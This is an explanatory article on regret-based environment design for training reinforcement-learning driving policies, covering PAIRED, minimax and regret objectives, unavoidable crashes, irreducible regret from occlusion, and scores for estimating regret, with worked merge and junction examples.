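# Regret-Based Environment Design for Training Driving Policies

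## Training a driving policy on scenarios chosen by an algorithm

Regret-based environment design trains a driving policy in simulated scenarios that a second algorithm, the designer, selects or builds. The policy is a learned controller that maps a car's sensor data to steering, throttle and braking, or to higher-level commands. The designer prioritises scenarios in which the policy falls furthest short of the best achievable result. The size of that shortfall is the policy's regret.

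The idea belongs to a field called unsupervised environment design, which Dennis, Jaques and colleagues named in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020). They tried it on mazes and a simulated hopping robot. Others have since applied it to race tracks, intersections and recorded traffic. Papers in the field usually call a scenario a "level", the policy the "student" and the designer the "teacher".

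### Reinforcement learning on a slip road

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical score. *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Liu, 2026), for example, models a car joining a motorway from a slip road. The state consists of every vehicle's position along and across the road, speed and heading. At each time step the policy picks an action, which in this model is an acceleration and a front-wheel angle, and the simulator computes the next state.

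Yan and Liu assume that the car's sensors give the policy the full state. In practice, the policy receives only an observation, a partial and local view in which a lorry may hide a motorcycle. Samvelyan (2024) also uses driving to explain this difference in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*. No car can have complete, current information about a whole city, so it has to rely on its own cameras and other sensors.

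Engineers can also choose how detailed a policy's actions are. *Scenario-Based Curriculum Generation for Multi-Agent Driving* (Brunnbauer, Berducci and colleagues, 2024) compared three levels of detail with four cars crossing an intersection in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. The policies gave direct steering and pedal commands, target points for a conventional controller to follow, or broad driving commands. With broad commands, a built-in controller kept the cars in their lanes and avoided most accidents, but the cars often deadlocked and completed few of their routes. With the other two kinds of action, the cars collided often early in training but completed more routes later. Which manoeuvres are possible therefore depends partly on the actions that engineers allow.

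After each action, the simulator returns a reward, a number that encodes the engineers' goals. Merging has no standard reward. *CARGO* (2026), a method for teams of cooperating cars, adds four weighted terms for collisions, speed, the time gap to the car in front, and late merging. The late-merging penalty is close to zero far from the end of the ramp and reaches its full size at the end. The reward in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026) includes a term that the car receives only when it completes the merge. Regret is the difference between two sums of such rewards, so it depends on what the engineers chose to include in them.

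The return is the sum of the rewards in one attempt, or episode, usually with later rewards discounted:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is typically a little below 1. If γ is 0.99 and the only reward is 1 for completing the merge, merging at step 50 gives a return of about 0.61, and merging at step 100 gives about 0.37. With this kind of reward, the best achievable return is higher in light traffic than in heavy traffic, because a car can merge sooner.

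The value function V(s) is the return to expect from state s onward if the current policy keeps driving. Its exact values are out of reach for any realistic road, so a neural network estimates them and improves alongside the policy. The temporal-difference error, or TD error, measures how far one step of driving departs from that estimate:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Suppose the network estimates the value at 0.4 while a lorry blocks the lane. The lorry moves over, no reward arrives yet, and the estimate rises to 0.7. The TD error is 0.99 × 0.7 − 0.4, or about 0.29, which means things went better than predicted. A negative error means they went worse.

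The advantage of an action is the expected return after taking it, minus V(s). If accelerating towards the gap has an expected return of 0.6 in a state worth 0.4, its advantage is 0.2, and training makes that action more likely. Algorithms commonly estimate the advantage by adding up the TD errors from the current step onward with shrinking weights, δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …, where λ is a second factor between 0 and 1. Brunnbauer and colleagues, like most people who work on environment design for driving, train with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which uses these estimates to update the policy but limits how far one update can move it. Training already computes the TD errors, and several designers reuse them to estimate regret.

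### Fixed scenarios, randomization and hand-made curricula

Training produces a policy with a high average return over the scenarios it meets, so a different mix of scenarios produces a different policy. A policy that has only merged into sparse traffic has had no practice at merging when nobody leaves a gap. Recorded traffic does not solve this by itself because common, low-risk situations dominate it, as Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lamarck's Driving School*. They trained policies on competing mixes of scenarios, kept the mixes whose policies drove best afterwards, and repeated the process in stages. This cut the loss in driving performance by up to 25% against their baseline. Judging each mix this way takes a round of training, so most methods choose scenarios using a signal that takes less computation, such as regret. Ye and colleagues doubt all of these signals because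 a mix can score well on realism, difficulty or risk and still do little to improve the policy.

The oldest approach is to train the policy on a fixed set of scenarios, often with other cars that drive at constant speed. The policy tends to overfit to these scenarios and fail on others.

Domain randomization draws each training scenario at random from a fixed distribution, regardless of the policy's ability. For the slip road, it might vary the ramp length, the traffic density and how aggressively the other drivers behave. *Automatic Curriculum Learning for Driving Scenarios* (Abouelazm, Weinstein et al., 2025) compared domain randomization with training on fixed scenarios, using intersections without traffic lights in CARLA. Both policies had the same network and number of training steps, and both were tested at intersections they had not seen. With traffic at half the maximum density, the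 policy trained on fixed scenarios succeeded in 45% of episodes and the one trained on randomized scenarios in 71%. At full density, the figures were 16% and 35%. The policy trained on fixed scenarios drove closer to the target speed of 3 metres per second but crashed more often.

Randomizing the training scenarios is a large improvement on using a fixed set, and it takes little compute. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (Koprulu, Paz et al., 2026) describes randomization as the standard scheme in today's fastest driving simulators, which run hundreds of scenes at once. Randomization has two weaknesses.

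Randomization wastes training time. Koprulu and colleagues note that many of the scenarios are too easy to teach anything, or too hard for the current policy to make progress on. Learning can also be erratic. In Abouelazm and colleagues' test at three-quarters density, success under randomization was 25% after one million updates, 14% after 1.25 million, and 55% after two million.

The other weakness is that random draws seldom produce structure. Blocks scattered at random over a grid almost never line up into corridors, and Dennis and colleagues found that policies trained on such grids solved none of their trials in two hand-built mazes. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) similarly observed in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* that randomly generated race tracks have average complexity and few sharp turns.

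A hand-made curriculum orders scenarios from easy to hard. Abouelazm and colleagues describe earlier driving curricula that add vehicles and pedestrians in stages, moving on once the policy succeeds often enough. With recorded traffic, a simple version ranks scenes by the number of vehicles or by their average speed. These curricula can work well, but they take expert labour and have to be redone for each new environment. They also depend on a person's guess about which scenarios will be difficult for the policy. For example, ranking by number of vehicles would treat a crowded motorway moving at walking pace as harder than a half-empty one at full speed, although the crowded one may be easier to join.

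### An environment with free parameters

To let an algorithm choose scenarios, one first has to say what it may vary. The usual formal object is the underspecified partially observable Markov decision process, or underspecified POMDP, which Dennis and colleagues introduced. An ordinary POMDP describes one fully specified environment. The underspecified version adds one element, Θ:

⟨A, O, Θ, S, T, I, R, γ⟩

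A is the set of actions, O the set of observations, S the set of states and Θ the set of free parameters. The transition function T gives the probability of each next state, given the current state, the action and a particular setting θ of the free parameters. I maps a state to an observation, R gives the reward, and γ is the discount factor. Fixing θ gives one ordinary POMDP, which is one scenario. V(π, θ) is the expected return of a policy π from the start of that scenario.

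Dennis et al. let θ change at every time step, so it can represent things such as gusts of wind. In driving, θ mostly stays fixed for an episode. Brunnbauer et al. and Koprulu et al. use a version for several drivers, in which θ also determines who is on the road.

What θ contains differs a good deal from one kind of driving to another.

On a race track, the algorithm chooses the shape of the circuit. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) describes the standard set-up, which Jiang and colleagues introduced. The algorithm places 12 control points one after another on a 10 by 10 grid, and smooth Bézier curves join them into a closed loop. This allows up to 10²⁴ sequences of points, far too many to try. The policy sees a 96 by 96 pixel bird's-eye image and outputs steering, gas and brake. It earns reward for each new piece of track it covers and loses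 a little at every time step.

Brunnbauer and colleagues describe an intersection scenario with five parameters: the car's route (straight on, left or right), the number of other vehicles, their target speed, whether they keep a safe distance, and whether they obey traffic lights. Abouelazm and colleagues use a more detailed description, a graph whose nodes are points along the lanes. Each node is empty or holds the learning car, another road user or an obstacle. Further parameters set where everyone is going, how fast the others drive and how far they stray from the centre of the lane. Nodes lie only on valid road positions, so every vehicle starts somewhere sensible, but the learning car may still be unable to get through.

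With recorded traffic, θ is just a number that identifies which scene to load. Koprulu and colleagues train this way on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which holds roughly 100,000 scenes. The designer can choose a scene but cannot change the positions of the cars in it.

### Designers, transfer and equilibrium

A designer is a rule that maps the current policy to a probability distribution over Θ. Domain randomization is the limiting case in which the distribution does not depend on the policy. A minimax designer is rewarded for minimizing the policy's return, and a regret-based designer for maximizing its regret. Some designers construct new scenarios, while others replay the most useful ones already seen. Under any of these rules, training repeats a loop in which the designer supplies scenarios, the policy trains on them, and the designer responds to the changed policy.

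The final test is usually zero-shot transfer, meaning how well the policy drives, without further training, in kinds of scenarios it never trained on. For example, a policy trained only on computer-generated loops might be tested on a Formula One circuit. This is harder than a test on new scenarios from the training generator, and the two are easy to confuse when papers report "unseen" scenarios.

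Much of the theory treats the designer and the policy as players in a game and describes what holds at a Nash equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing strategy alone. On the slip road, suppose that the joining car accelerates into the gap and the car on the motorway eases off. They are in equilibrium if the joining car would only lose time by holding back and the motorway car would only risk a crash by pressing on. The reverse, in which the motorway car goes first, can also be an equilibrium. The designer and the policy are in equilibrium when no other choice of scenarios would raise the designer's reward against this policy, and no other policy would do better on these scenarios.

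Guarantees of this sort apply only if training reaches equilibrium. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that learning with several players may never converge, and Yan and Liu have to restrict their game for merging cars to a special class to ensure that it does. Experiments are therefore needed to show how close a real training run comes to equilibrium.

### Mastered, winnable and unwinnable scenarios

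For a given policy, scenarios fall into three groups. Some it has already mastered, such as merging onto an empty motorway, and further practice adds little. Others are winnable, but the policy has not yet learned how to win them. For example, the traffic may have a single gap that the car can reach only by accelerating early. The rest are unwinnable, because no policy can reach the goal without a collision or other failure. A car might start 30 metres from the barrier at the end of the ramp, travelling at 100 kilometres an hour, with an unbroken line of traffic alongside. It has no gap to merge into, and even hard braking, at 8 metres per second squared, would take about 48 metres to stop it.

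The policy learns from the middle group, the scenarios that are winnable but that it has not yet won, although some of these are still too hard to teach it anything. Which scenarios it has mastered changes during training. The set of unwinnable scenarios stays the same as long as the other road users follow fixed rules and the engineers don't change which actions the car can take.

A winnable scenario and an unwinnable one can look the same in the training data if the car crashes every time in both, so that its return is equally low. A designer that selects scenarios by low return alone cannot tell them apart. *PAIRED* (Jaques and Dennis, 2021) shows a maze from a minimax designer in which the policy cannot reach the goal and so has nothing to learn. Regret should help because it compares the policy's result with the best achievable one, and is zero when no policy could do better. But the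 best achievable result is rarely known and has to be estimated. Driving complicates this further because a car that cannot merge may still stop safely or crash at speed, and most reward functions score those two failures differently. Experiments as well as theory are therefore needed to determine whether a designer can find hard scenarios for a driving policy without filling its training with impossible ones.

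## What minimax and regret-based designers are rewarded for

A minimax designer and a regret-based designer can start from the same scenarios and the same record of how the policy drove in them, but they optimize different quantities. The minimax designer picks the scenario with the lowest return:

θ = argmin V(π, θ)

The regret-based designer picks the scenario with the highest regret. If π* is the best policy for a scenario, then:

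Regret(π, θ) = V(π*, θ) − V(π, θ)

Suppose a car practises four merges with the following invented returns.

| Merge | Best possible return | Current policy's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Light traffic | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 2. One early gap | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| 3. Dense traffic | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| 4. Lane blocked | −10 | −10 | 0 |

The minimax designer picks the blocked lane, and the regret-based designer picks the second merge. The policy scores slightly lower in the third merge than in the second, but it has less to gain there, because no policy could earn more than 7 in such dense traffic.

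Practice in the blocked lane cannot raise the return of −10, so the minimax designer will pick that lane again in the next round. This matters because many researchers train driving policies against a generator that changes the paths of nearby vehicles to cause collisions. In *From Attacks to Curricula*, Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) write this objective in minimax form and explain that, without constraints, it can lead to unavoidable collisions. The policy then receives a large penalty whatever it does, so no action has a higher advantage than any other and the update has no useful direction. They argue that the policy becomes over-cautious instead of learning to evade.

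Dennis and colleagues saw something similar with their simulated hopping robot. The designer could push on the robot's joints, at first with a tenth of the robot's strength and, after 300 training iterations, with equal strength. Once the minimax designer matched the robot's strength, it drove the robot's return to zero for the rest of training. A regret-based designer with the same strength kept the task feasible.

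### Why regret favours the easiest unsolved scenario

If every policy would earn −10 in the blocked lane, the best possible return equals the current policy's return, so the regret is zero. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025), which deals with agents that must cooperate with unfamiliar partners, makes the same argument about situations where everyone gets the worst possible score. Regret is also zero in a scenario that the policy has mastered, so a regret-based designer has no reason to choose either kind of scenario.

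Dennis and colleagues go further and argue that regret favours the easiest scenario that the policy cannot yet solve. This depends on finishing sooner earning a higher reward, which discounting ensures. In the earlier slip-road example, merging at step 50 gave a return of 0.61 and merging at step 100 gave 0.37. Suppose these are the best possible returns in lighter and heavier traffic. A beginner that never merges earns 0 in both, so its regrets are 0.61 and 0.37, and the designer starts with the lighter traffic. Once the policy can merge there, that regret falls towards zero and the designer moves to the heavier traffic, which creates a curriculum without anyone writing it by hand.

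Jaques and Dennis illustrate this with a learner that scores zero on everything, and the result depends on that assumption. Suppose the beginner stops safely in the lighter traffic but crashes in the heavier, for a return of −0.5. Its regret is then 0.61 in the lighter traffic and 0.87 in the heavier, so the designer starts with the harder merge.

"Easy" here means that a perfect driver would finish quickly, not that the scenario is easy to learn. The second merge in the table has a best return of 10 because its gap comes early, but reaching that gap may take a burst of acceleration that a beginner would hardly ever try. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) warn in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* that high-regret scenarios may not help a policy learn at all.

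### PAIRED step by step

PAIRED, the method that Dennis and colleagues proposed, uses a second driver as a stand-in for the unknown best policy. The policy that the engineers want to train is the protagonist, and the second driver is the antagonist. Both start untrained. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The designer, itself a neural network, outputs the parameters of a scenario, such as the traffic at a merge.
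2. The protagonist and the antagonist each drive the scenario several times.
3. The algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's highest return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. Reinforcement learning updates all three networks. The designer's reward is the estimated regret.

In the original algorithm, the antagonist's reward is also the regret, and the protagonist's reward is the negative of the regret. Jiang and colleagues describe a version in which both drivers train on their ordinary returns and only the designer trains on regret. In any given scenario, the protagonist has the same objective in both versions, because it cannot change the antagonist's return.

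In the blocked lane, both drivers earn −10 and the designer earns nothing. In the second merge, the antagonist might earn 4, −10 and 9 in three attempts while the protagonist averages 3. The estimated regret is 9 − 3 = 6, close to the true value of 7. The designer gains by finding scenarios that the antagonist can handle and the protagonist cannot, and the antagonist's success proves that a scenario is winnable.

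The accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the antagonist drives. If neither driver has learned to merge in dense traffic, the estimate for the third merge may be close to zero, although the true regret is 5. The designer then gets little reward for proposing a merge that would be worth practising. Comparing the antagonist's best attempt with the protagonist's average can also produce a gap between equally skilled drivers whose returns vary by luck, but Dennis and colleagues found that this comparison reduced noise in the designer's reward.

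PAIRED worked fairly well in maze tests. In the two hand-built mazes where policies trained on random grids never reached the goal, the PAIRED policy reached it in 40% and 18% of trials, compared with 10% and 0% for a policy trained against a minimax designer. Jiang and colleagues found that on race tracks, PAIRED often produced simple layouts that happened to suit the antagonist.

### What the policy can do at equilibrium

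Training against a minimax designer pushes the policy to maximize its worst return, while training against a regret-based designer pushes it to minimize its worst regret. A policy that achieves the minimum is a minimax-regret policy. Dennis and colleagues trace the two rules to the statisticians Abraham Wald and Leonard Savage, who proposed them for decisions with unknown probabilities.

In a small example adapted from Dennis and colleagues, the two rules select different policies. A car will face either an open lane or a blocked one. Policy A stays at the top of the ramp and earns 0 in both cases. Policy B drives off and earns 100 if the lane is open and −1 if it is blocked. Wald's rule selects A, because its worst return is 0 and B's is −1. Savage's rule selects B, because its worst regret is 1 and A's is 100.

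Dennis and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which requires every success to earn a higher return than every failure. Let C be the gap between the lowest return for a success and the highest return for a failure. Returns must vary by less than C among successes, and by less than C among failures. If these conditions hold and some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, then a minimax-regret policy does too.

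The policy that succeeds in every winnable scenario has a worst-case regret below C. In any scenario, it and the best policy either both succeed or both fail, so the best policy beats it by less than C. Any policy that fails in a winnable scenario has a regret of at least C there, so it cannot have the lowest worst-case regret.

PAIRED arrives at a minimax-regret policy if the three players reach a Nash equilibrium in which the designer and antagonist also play their best joint response to the protagonist. The two can then be treated as a single player in a zero-sum game against the protagonist, so the standard minimax theorem applies.

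The joint condition is needed because a bad equilibrium can exist without it. Suppose the protagonist and antagonist have both mastered merging onto an empty road, both fail in traffic, and the designer proposes only empty roads. The designer gains nothing by switching to traffic, because both drivers fail there. The antagonist gains nothing by learning to merge in traffic, because the designer never proposes any. They would have to change together to gain. Without the joint condition, Dennis and colleagues can show only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every scenario, which is true in this example even though both are poor drivers.

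Training may not reach any equilibrium. Dennis and colleagues' analysis uses a finite table of deterministic policies, but PAIRED trains neural networks whose actions are partly random. Monette and colleagues argue that such a system is unlikely to settle at a Nash equilibrium because the objective is nonconvex in the policy's parameters and nonconcave in the designer's.

They propose a simpler designer that only adjusts the probability of drawing each scenario from a fixed list. It gets a bonus for spreading its choices, and it learns much faster than the policy. They prove that this set-up converges, but to a weaker kind of equilibrium, in which neither the designer nor the policy can improve much by small changes. A very different way of driving could still be better. In their experiments they relaxed some of the proof's assumptions because following them hurt performance, and the relaxed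 method beat earlier ones in two of three environments. Most work in the field still relies on the conditional guarantee. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026), for example, restates it with both the equilibrium and the reward conditions.

### Unavoidable crashes with a better and a worse outcome

The blocked lane had zero regret because every policy earned −10 there. Suppose the engineers grade crashes by severity instead. Good braking in the blocked lane then earns −4, while the current policy, which brakes late, earns −12. The regret is 8, higher than the 7 in the second merge, so the regret-based designer picks the blocked lane even though no policy can avoid the crash there.

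Regret therefore excludes scenarios in which nothing can be improved. An unwinnable scenario is excluded only if every policy would fail equally badly, but a car that cannot avoid a collision can usually still affect how severe it is.

Porav and Newman (2019), in *Imminent Collision Mitigation with Reinforcement Learning and Vision*, compared the two kinds of reward in the CARLA simulator. Their scenarios began between 0.25 and 1.5 seconds before impact, and the policy could both brake and steer. One policy lost a fixed amount for each person involved in a collision. The other lost an amount based on published models of injury. For a pedestrian hit at v kilometres an hour, the model puts the risk of death at

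P = 1 / (1 + e^(6.9 − 0.09v))

This gives about 57% at 80 kilometres an hour and 8% at 50. If a collision is certain and the car can only choose its speed, the fixed penalty is the same for both impacts, so the regret is zero. Under the graded penalty, a policy that hits the pedestrian at 80 when it could have slowed to 50 has a regret of about 0.49. Both policies did better than braking in a straight line, and the one with the graded penalty did best. Porav and Newman report that the collision rate fell by up to 60%, so steering avoided some of these crashes.

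Engineers have good reasons to want this skill. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, tests its cars in conflicts that other road users start, and it counts serious injuries as well as collisions, according to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022). It compares the results with a model of an attentive, unimpaired human driver. In reconstructions of real fatal crashes, that model prevented 84% of the serious-injury risk when it replaced the driver responding to someone else's action. Regulators ask for mitigation too. A UN forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The draft, as quoted in Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), requires a system to try to reduce the severity of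 any collision it cannot avoid.

Training on unavoidable crashes takes time away from learning to merge, but with a regret-based designer this should be temporary. Once the policy has learned to brake well and gets −4 in the blocked lane, its regret there is zero and the second merge has the highest regret. A minimax designer would keep choosing the blocked lane, since −4 is still the lowest return of the four. On balance, some practice at mitigating crashes looks beneficial. It becomes a problem if the scenario space contains so many different unavoidable crashes that the policy never gets through them, or if errors in estimating regret keep bringing them back.

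The size of the crash penalties also affects the guarantee about winnable scenarios. Suppose successful merges earn between 7 and 10 and failures between −12 and −4. The gap C between the worst success and the best failure is 11. Returns vary by 3 among successes and 8 among failures, both less than C, so the conditions on the rewards hold. If the worst crash earns −40 instead of −12, returns vary by 36 among failures and the conditions no longer hold.

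Suppose a lorry hides whether the lane ahead is open, and the policy must either drive on or brake early. Driving on earns 7 if the lane is open and −40 if it is blocked. Braking early earns −4 either way. Driving on has a worst regret of 36 and braking early has a worst regret of 11, so the minimax-regret policy brakes and misses the merge even when the lane is open. If driving on into a blocked lane earns −12 instead, its worst regret is only 8, and the policy merges. Engineers who penalize crashes steeply may be right to accept more caution, but they can no longer rely on the theorem.

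Keeping unavoidable crashes out of training altogether requires a separate test for them. Mei and colleagues add a constraint to the minimax objective that requires the best achievable return in a scenario to be above a safety threshold. A threshold of 0 excludes the blocked lane whether its best return is −10 or −4. Since nobody can compute the best return over all possible policies, they use a rule-based expert driver to guide their generator towards scenarios that a car can resolve.

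*Teach-to-Crash* (2026), a method for generating test scenarios, uses a rough physical check instead. It counts a collision as avoidable if, at some sampled moment in the last two seconds, the car had at least 5 metres of free space to the side or enough clear road ahead to stop. The stopping distance assumes braking at 6.5 metres per second squared and adds a margin of 1.5 metres, which comes to about 61 metres at 100 kilometres an hour. In the earlier example of an unwinnable merge, the car has 30 metres of ramp left at that speed and fails both parts of the check.

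### Regret that comes from a blocked view

Regret compares the policy with the best policy for one particular scenario, and that best policy can act as if it knew the scenario. A real driver often does not know it. *Integrating occlusion awareness in urban motion prediction for enhanced autonomous vehicle navigation* (2024) measured the resulting delay at a simulated junction, where a car had to turn left across two lanes of priority traffic while a stopped vehicle blocked its view. A planner that allowed for hidden vehicles waited until it could see, and arrived 3.8 seconds later than a planner that could see everything. At ten time steps a second and a discount factor of 0.99, that delay alone would cut the reward for arriving by about 32%, a loss that a sensible driver with the blocked view cannot avoid.

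Some regret is irreducible, meaning that no policy can avoid it in every environment. Consider two junctions that look identical because a lorry hides the crossing road, which is empty at one junction and has a motorcycle coming at the other. Pulling out at once earns 10 if the road is empty and −10 if it is not. Waiting for a clear view earns 6 in both cases. A policy that always waits has a regret of 4 at the empty junction, and a policy that always pulls out has a regret of 16 at the junction with the motorcycle. The lowest worst-case regret any policy can achieve is 3.2, which requires pulling out without a clear view one time in five.

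*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) gives a formula that separates the two parts of the regret over a mix of scenarios:

expected regret = (best expected return of any one policy − current expected return) + lowest expected regret of any one policy

If the two junctions are equally common, a policy that always pulls out has an expected return of 0 and an expected regret of 8. Always waiting is the best single policy, with an expected return of 6 and an expected regret of 2. Training can therefore remove only 6 of the 8 points of regret, but the designer is rewarded for all 8.

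Minimax regret can select a policy that pulls out blind one time in five, which few engineers would want, because the rule does not depend on how often a motorcycle is there. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, studied this problem with invisible black ice on a race track. In their realistic test, each piece of track had, on average, about a 6% chance of being icy. They trained one policy with robust PLR, which stores randomly generated scenarios with high estimated regret and trains only on those. The method chose too little ice, probably because ice-free tracks allow higher returns and therefore larger regrets.

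On Formula One layouts with realistic amounts of ice, the robust PLR policy scored 543 on average and a policy trained with domain randomization scored 581, a small difference relative to the noise. Robust PLR scored 618 when it could choose the shape of the track but had to draw the ice at realistic rates. The researchers' own method, SAMPLR, also lets the designer choose the ice. Before each update, it redraws the ice that the policy could not have seen, using realistic odds given what has happened so far. SAMPLR scored 616 in the realistic test and 195 with ice on 40% of the track, where the version of robust PLR trained with realistic ice scored 75.

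Irreducible regret can also stall learning. Suppose the designer can choose between the two blind junctions and the four merges. It picks the second and third merges until the policy's regret there falls below 3.2. After that, the junctions continue to have the highest regret, because no policy can do better on them. The policy then gets no more practice on the merges, even if it is still 3 points short on each and could learn to drive them perfectly.

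*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) calls this regret stagnation and demonstrates it in experiments. In one, the designer could choose ordinary mazes or T-shaped ones in which the policy had to guess whether to turn left or right. Guessing carried a regret of 1, while regret in an ordinary maze could not exceed 0.9. Under robust PLR, using exact regret rather than an estimate, the policy trained almost entirely on the T-shaped mazes and did poorly on ordinary ones. In another experiment, the policy had to pull the correct one of 64 levers, and the designer decided whether to reveal which one it was. The stakes were higher when the policy had to guess, so under robust PLR it practised guessing and failed even when the correct lever was revealed.

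Their remedy changes the objective and proceeds in stages. The first stage plays the ordinary game and produces a minimax-regret policy and a set of scenarios that the designer uses at equilibrium. The method then fixes the policy's behaviour for every sequence of observations that could arise in those scenarios. In the next stage, the designer must choose from the remaining scenarios, and the policy can change only what it does after other observations. The stages repeat until the designer has covered every scenario. Beukman and colleagues prove that the final policy keeps the original bound on its worst regret, and that no stage raises the worst regret among the remaining scenarios. In the driving example, the second stage would keep the car's behaviour at blind junctions fixed and return to the merges.

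The ReMiDi algorithm approximates this with a single policy and a few stages. It solved more ordinary mazes than robust PLR and always pulled the correct lever when it was visible. It also did better in a test with four simulated walking robots, where the designer could replace walking with an impossible guessing task. The four-legged "ant" robot earned an average of 257 with ReMiDi, −50 with robust PLR and −49 with a minimax designer.

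ReMiDi would be harder to apply to cars because it requires determining whether a sequence of observations could have come from an earlier set of scenarios. Beukman and colleagues could compute that exactly in their small environments, but two drives hardly ever produce identical camera images, so a car would need a learned model to judge which ones are equivalent. The method also keeps whatever behavior the first stage learned, including pulling out blind one time in five. Each stage assumes an equilibrium that training may not reach. The problem may also be less common than these experiments suggest, since Beukman and colleagues designed them to produce it. They note that it has not caused much trouble in many earlier benchmarks, partly because current regret estimates are too imprecise for a designer to keep choosing such scenarios.

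## Estimating regret and replaying high-regret scenarios

PAIRED needs a second driver to estimate regret. Most later methods drop that driver and estimate regret by comparing the policy's own attempts at a scenario with the value network's predictions or with the best earlier attempt. They also store scenarios with high estimated regret and replay them.

### Scores from the policy's own driving

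Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, scored scenarios by mean absolute advantage, which many papers call the L1 value loss. Write Aₜ for the advantage estimate at step t, the weighted sum of TD errors that training already computes. Over a drive of T steps, the score is

(1/T) Σ |Aₜ|

Without the absolute value, outcomes better and worse than predicted would cancel out. The three researchers reasoned that a policy gets mixed results in scenarios at the edge of its ability, so the value network often predicts wrongly there. In scenarios far beyond its ability, the policy fails every time, so the network learns to predict failure and the score is low.

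This score measures surprise rather than room for improvement. In later work on replay-guided design, Jiang and colleagues warned that it can push training towards policies with highly variable results, and they proposed two scores that approximate regret more closely.

Positive value loss counts only the good surprises:

(1/T) Σ max(Aₜ, 0)

When a drive earns a higher return than predicted, the excess is a rough estimate of regret because it shows that a better return was possible. The estimate is biased because it depends on what the current policy does. If the policy never tries a manoeuvre that would earn a higher return, the estimate misses the regret from not using it.

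MaxMC, short for maximum Monte Carlo, uses the highest return that the policy has ever achieved in the scenario, R_max:

(1/T) Σ (R_max − V(sₜ))

This estimate is too low until the policy has driven the scenario well at least once. It also works best when the reward comes at the end of an episode. Halfway round a race track, the value network predicts only the reward still to come, while R_max counts the whole lap. For their race tracks, Jiang and colleagues therefore used only the value prediction at the start, which gives the estimate R_max − V(s₀).

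Learnability is a rival score that does not try to estimate regret. If the policy succeeds in a fraction p of its attempts, learnability is

p(1 − p)

Learnability is p(1 − p), where p is the policy's success rate. It peaks at 0.25 when the policy succeeds half the time, and is zero when the policy always succeeds or always fails. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) interpret p as the chance that an attempt gives the policy something to learn from, and 1 − p as the room left for improvement. If a success earns 1, a failure earns 0 and some policy always succeeds, the true regret is 1 − p, so learnability is regret multiplied by p. Korshunova, Jiang and colleagues (2021) had already tried a similar idea in *Return Dispersion as an Estimator of Learning Potential for Prioritized Level Replay*, scoring scenarios by how widely their returns vary.

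The scores can differ a lot for the same merge. Take the merge with one early gap, where the best possible return was 10 and the policy averaged 3. If a successful merge earns 10 and a crash earns −10, the policy succeeds in 65% of attempts. For simplicity, suppose each drive has three steps, with all the reward at the end and γ = λ = 1. The advantage at each step is then the final return minus the network's prediction at that step. Suppose the network predicts 3, 5 and 7 during a successful drive, and 3, 0 and −6 during one that ends in a crash.

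| Score | After a success | After a crash | Average over many drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute advantage | 5 | 9 | 6.4 |
| Positive value loss | 5 | 0 | 3.3 |
| MaxMC, with R_max = 10 | 5 | 11 | 7.1 |
| True regret | 7 | 7 | 7 |

MaxMC comes close on average, but only because an earlier attempt already achieved the best possible return. Positive value loss is 5 or 0, depending on the last attempt. Learnability is 0.65 × 0.35, or about 0.23, close to its maximum.

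### A hard merge and an impossible one

In two example merges, the policy has crashed every time, for a return of −10. In the hard merge, a burst of acceleration would reach a gap and earn 10, but the policy has never tried it. The impossible merge has no gap. The value network has learned to predict −10 throughout both.

| Score | Hard merge | Impossible merge |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute advantage | 0 | 0 |
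| Positive value loss | 0 | 0 |
| MaxMC | −10 − (−10) = 0 | −10 − (−10) = 0 |
| Learnability | 0 × 1 = 0 | 0 × 1 = 0 |
| True regret | 20 | 0 |

A designer using any of the four scores would reject the impossible merge, as it should, but it would also reject the hard merge, which has the maximum regret on this scale. No formula based on the same returns and predictions could distinguish the two merges, because those values are identical in both. A minimax designer would choose both. In practice, a designer that uses these scores avoids unwinnable scenarios by avoiding every scenario the policy reliably fails, including winnable ones.

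A single success separates the two. Suppose random variation in the policy's actions gets the car through the hard merge on the twentieth attempt. R_max becomes 10, and MaxMC rises to about 20, the true regret, and stays there until the network starts to predict better results. Positive value loss also rises, but returns to about 0 after the next crash. Learnability is only 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.05, so the merge ranks below many that the policy completes more often. MaxMC is the best of the four here, provided the success was not a fluke. If the other cars behave randomly, one lucky gap can set R_max at a level that no policy could reach on average. Samvelyan calls misestimating regret a fundamental challenge for the field, partly because randomness can make a scenario look more useful than it is.

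The policy may need many attempts before its first success. If it completes a merge 5% of the time, ten attempts will all end in crashes about 60% of the time.

In a deterministic simulator, one success proves that a scenario is winnable, while a failure may only mean that the policy is still weak. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Yu and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps a list of scenarios that some version of the policy has won, and trains a classifier on a mixture of that list and fresh attempts to predict whether a scenario is winnable. If the list gets 90% of the weight and a listed scenario is equally common in both sources, the ideal classifier rates that scenario at least 90% likely to be winnable, even if the current policy fails there every time.

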